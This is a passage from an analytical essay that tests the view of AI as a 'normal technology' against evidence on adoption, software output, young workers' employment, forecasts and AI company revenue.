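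Other critics object mainly to the word "normal". The Effective Altruism Forum post *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* cites an interview in which Narayanan imagined company heads leaving most or all of their big decisions to AI. It would be odd to call a technology normal if it could run a company. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that "AI as Technology" might have been a better title. The objection shows how little their view has in common with the forecast that AI will only ever handle simple work.

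In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the writer Derek Thompson asks whether AI is normal and accepts only half of the argument. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, he agrees about jobs, because economic growth has been average, American unemployment is below 5%, and even some occupations that looked vulnerable have more workers and higher wages than before. But he doesn't think AI's dangers will arrive slowly. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that a criminal who uses AI to attack a company's computers doesn't have to retrain staff or wait for a regulator. Harmful uses could therefore become sophisticated while most legitimate ones are still simple.

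Narayanan and Kapoor's essay makes few testable predictions. One is that AI won't do much better than trained people, especially in teams, at forecasting events such as elections. The Hindustan Times has since reported that AI beats some of the best human forecasters. This is some evidence against the prediction but doesn't refute it, because a team with simple software is harder to beat than a person alone. Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that they haven't said exactly how much better AI would have to do to prove them wrong.

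### How many people use AI, and for what

About 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT came out. At a similar stage, only about 20% had used a personal computer. But Narayanan and Kapoor point out that most people used AI rarely, so it accounted for 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. A computer also cost far more than a chatbot, so people who bought one presumably meant to use it a lot.

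They are equally sceptical that ChatGPT's reaching 100 million users in two months is a reason to expect faster change than with electricity, as Sarma and colleagues suggest. ChatGPT apparently took about another year to reach 200 million. Trying a free website out of curiosity is much easier than changing how one works, and two months is too short to show whether many people have changed how they work.

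AI was common in medicine in 2024, but its most demanding use was still rare and growing slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which most American doctors said they used AI, which included having it type up dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before.

Another of their examples partly undermines their case. OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, did much better on hard questions than its ordinary models. Yet nearly a year after their release, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used them on any given day. Use rose dramatically after OpenAI released GPT-5, which switches to reasoning automatically. Apparently the obstacle for most users had been having to choose a reasoning model from a menu. It isn't clear how many of the other obstacles to adoption could be removed as easily, and how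 many are more like the factory buildings.

AI adoption among firms is growing steadily. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) gives figures from a regular US Census Bureau survey, in which about 18% of firms used AI in November 2025 and about 22% did in July 2026. If the share keeps growing by four percentage points every eight months, it will be about 49% at the end of 2030. If it instead follows an S-shaped curve, with its log-odds growing at a steady rate, it will be about 60%.

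On the first projection, about 51% of firms still wouldn't use AI at the end of 2030, and on the second, about 40% wouldn't, though two readings are a poor basis for either number. The survey also counts firms rather than workers, so a hairdresser with two employees has the same weight as a bank with 100,000. Since large firms adopt AI more often, the share of people who work for a firm that uses it must be higher than the share of firms that use it.

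Large companies have gone further. According to McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting that AI had any effect on their operating profit stayed at 37%. Arab News' *The long road to a post-AI world* attributes this to firms adding AI tools without changing their old systems, a pattern Narayanan and Kapoor would also expect.

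The flat 37% is weaker evidence than it looks. A firm that saved $1 million last year and $50 million this year counts the same in both surveys, so profits from AI could grow a great deal without changing the share. Even a perfectly random sample of 1,719 respondents, the number surveyed, could be off by about two percentage points. Managers also have to guess how much of their profit is due to AI.

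### More code, but not much more software

Software is the best place to see whether greater ability leads to greater output, because programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records of their work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but releases of finished software rose by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match (MIT Sloan, 2026, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*).

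The gap between code and releases makes sense if a team also spends time deciding what to build, reviewing code and dealing with customers. Suppose coding takes 36% of the time needed for a release, and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast (an increase of 180%). A release then takes 0.64 + 0.36/2.8 ≈ 0.77 of the time it used to, so the same team can make about 30% more releases. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the team could make only about 56% more, since the other work would still take 64% of the original time (1/0.64 ≈ 1.56).

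The 36% is only the share that would reproduce the result, and more activity doesn't necessarily mean faster work. A programmer with an AI assistant may save changes more often, or try three versions of a feature and throw away two. But the example shows how AI could become excellent at one part of a job without changing the total very much. To get past this limit, it has to take over the other parts too, several of which are harder to check than code.

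Downloads also depend on how much time people spend on their phones. That time won't double because there are twice as many apps, so many of the extra releases may compete for the same users. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a similar problem in law, where AI may help both sides in a dispute write longer arguments. Each side would have to keep up with the other, and the client would be no better off.

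### Are young workers losing jobs?

Studies of employment appear to disagree. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, find that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations and matched their answers to official records. They found no effect on pay or hours, and could rule out an average effect of more than about 1%.

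Both results could be correct. The Danish data end in 2024 and mostly cover people who already had jobs, while the gap in the newer American data is among people starting out. A firm can reduce its junior staff without dismissing anyone by hiring fewer people each year, and experienced staff may notice no difference in their pay. Young people are also a small part of the workforce, so a 19% gap among some of them hardly changes the national unemployment rate.

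It is harder to show that AI caused the gap. Technology firms hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out. This would have hurt young programmers even without AI. In the original 2025 version of their study, Brynjolfsson and his colleagues still found a gap when they compared workers within the same firm. That makes interest rates a less likely explanation, but a firm short of money may stop hiring junior programmers before it stops hiring other staff.

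If AI did cause the gap, that would fit a technology that mostly does simple work. Firms often give new recruits the short, well-defined tasks that AI does best, such as fixing small faults or writing first drafts, so AI could make it harder for graduates to find a first job without doing anything difficult. A large effect on young workers in 2030 would therefore not show that AI had moved beyond simple applications.

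### What forecasters expected of adoption and revenue

Forecasters underestimated the use of AI, but by much less than they underestimated its abilities. According to Todd, most members of the LEAP panel expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. Todd expects 12% by 2027. For 2030, the panel's median expert forecast that AI would assist with 18% of work hours. If the two measures are comparable, use would have to grow about 26% a year for five years to get from 5.7% to 18%. That forecast now looks cautious given how fast adoption has grown so far.

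The 5.7% of work done with AI assistance is already more than the 4.6% that Acemoglu expected AI to change within ten years. But his figure covers only work on which firms make a substantial saving, while the 5.7% includes uses as minor as asking a chatbot to check the spelling of a letter, so the comparison doesn't refute him. The estimate for 2024 that Narayanan and Kapoor cite assumes that AI makes people 25% more productive in the hours when they use it. If so, using it for 5.7% of work would have raised output per hour by 1.4%. Labour is a little over half of costs, so total factor productivity would be up by about 0.8%, more than Acemoglu expects by 2034.

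That may be too optimistic, because people don't always turn the time they save into more work. They may also misjudge the saving, like the experienced programmers who believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. In Humlum and Vestergaard's survey, people who used chatbots saved only about 3% of their working time. We can't check the 0.8% against national statistics, because a change that size over three years is smaller than the usual fluctuations.

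Revenue grew faster than most people expected. Superforecasters predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached about $100 billion by July. Todd was more optimistic, with a median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of the year, though he concedes that this may be too high.

Even so, $100 billion is only about 0.1% of the world's economic output. If customers gained three dollars for every dollar they paid, the benefit would still be about 0.3% of world output. Revenue can therefore grow fast while the effect on the economy remains too small to see.

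Most forecasters also expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. This was an easy forecast to get right, and people with very different views made it. Todd thought there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, but he also wrote that most of the economy would carry on as normal for a while. Narayanan and Kapoor expected the same for the opposite reason. So we can't tell from the normal growth figures of 2026 which of them is right. The figures for 2028 and 2029 will be a much better test.
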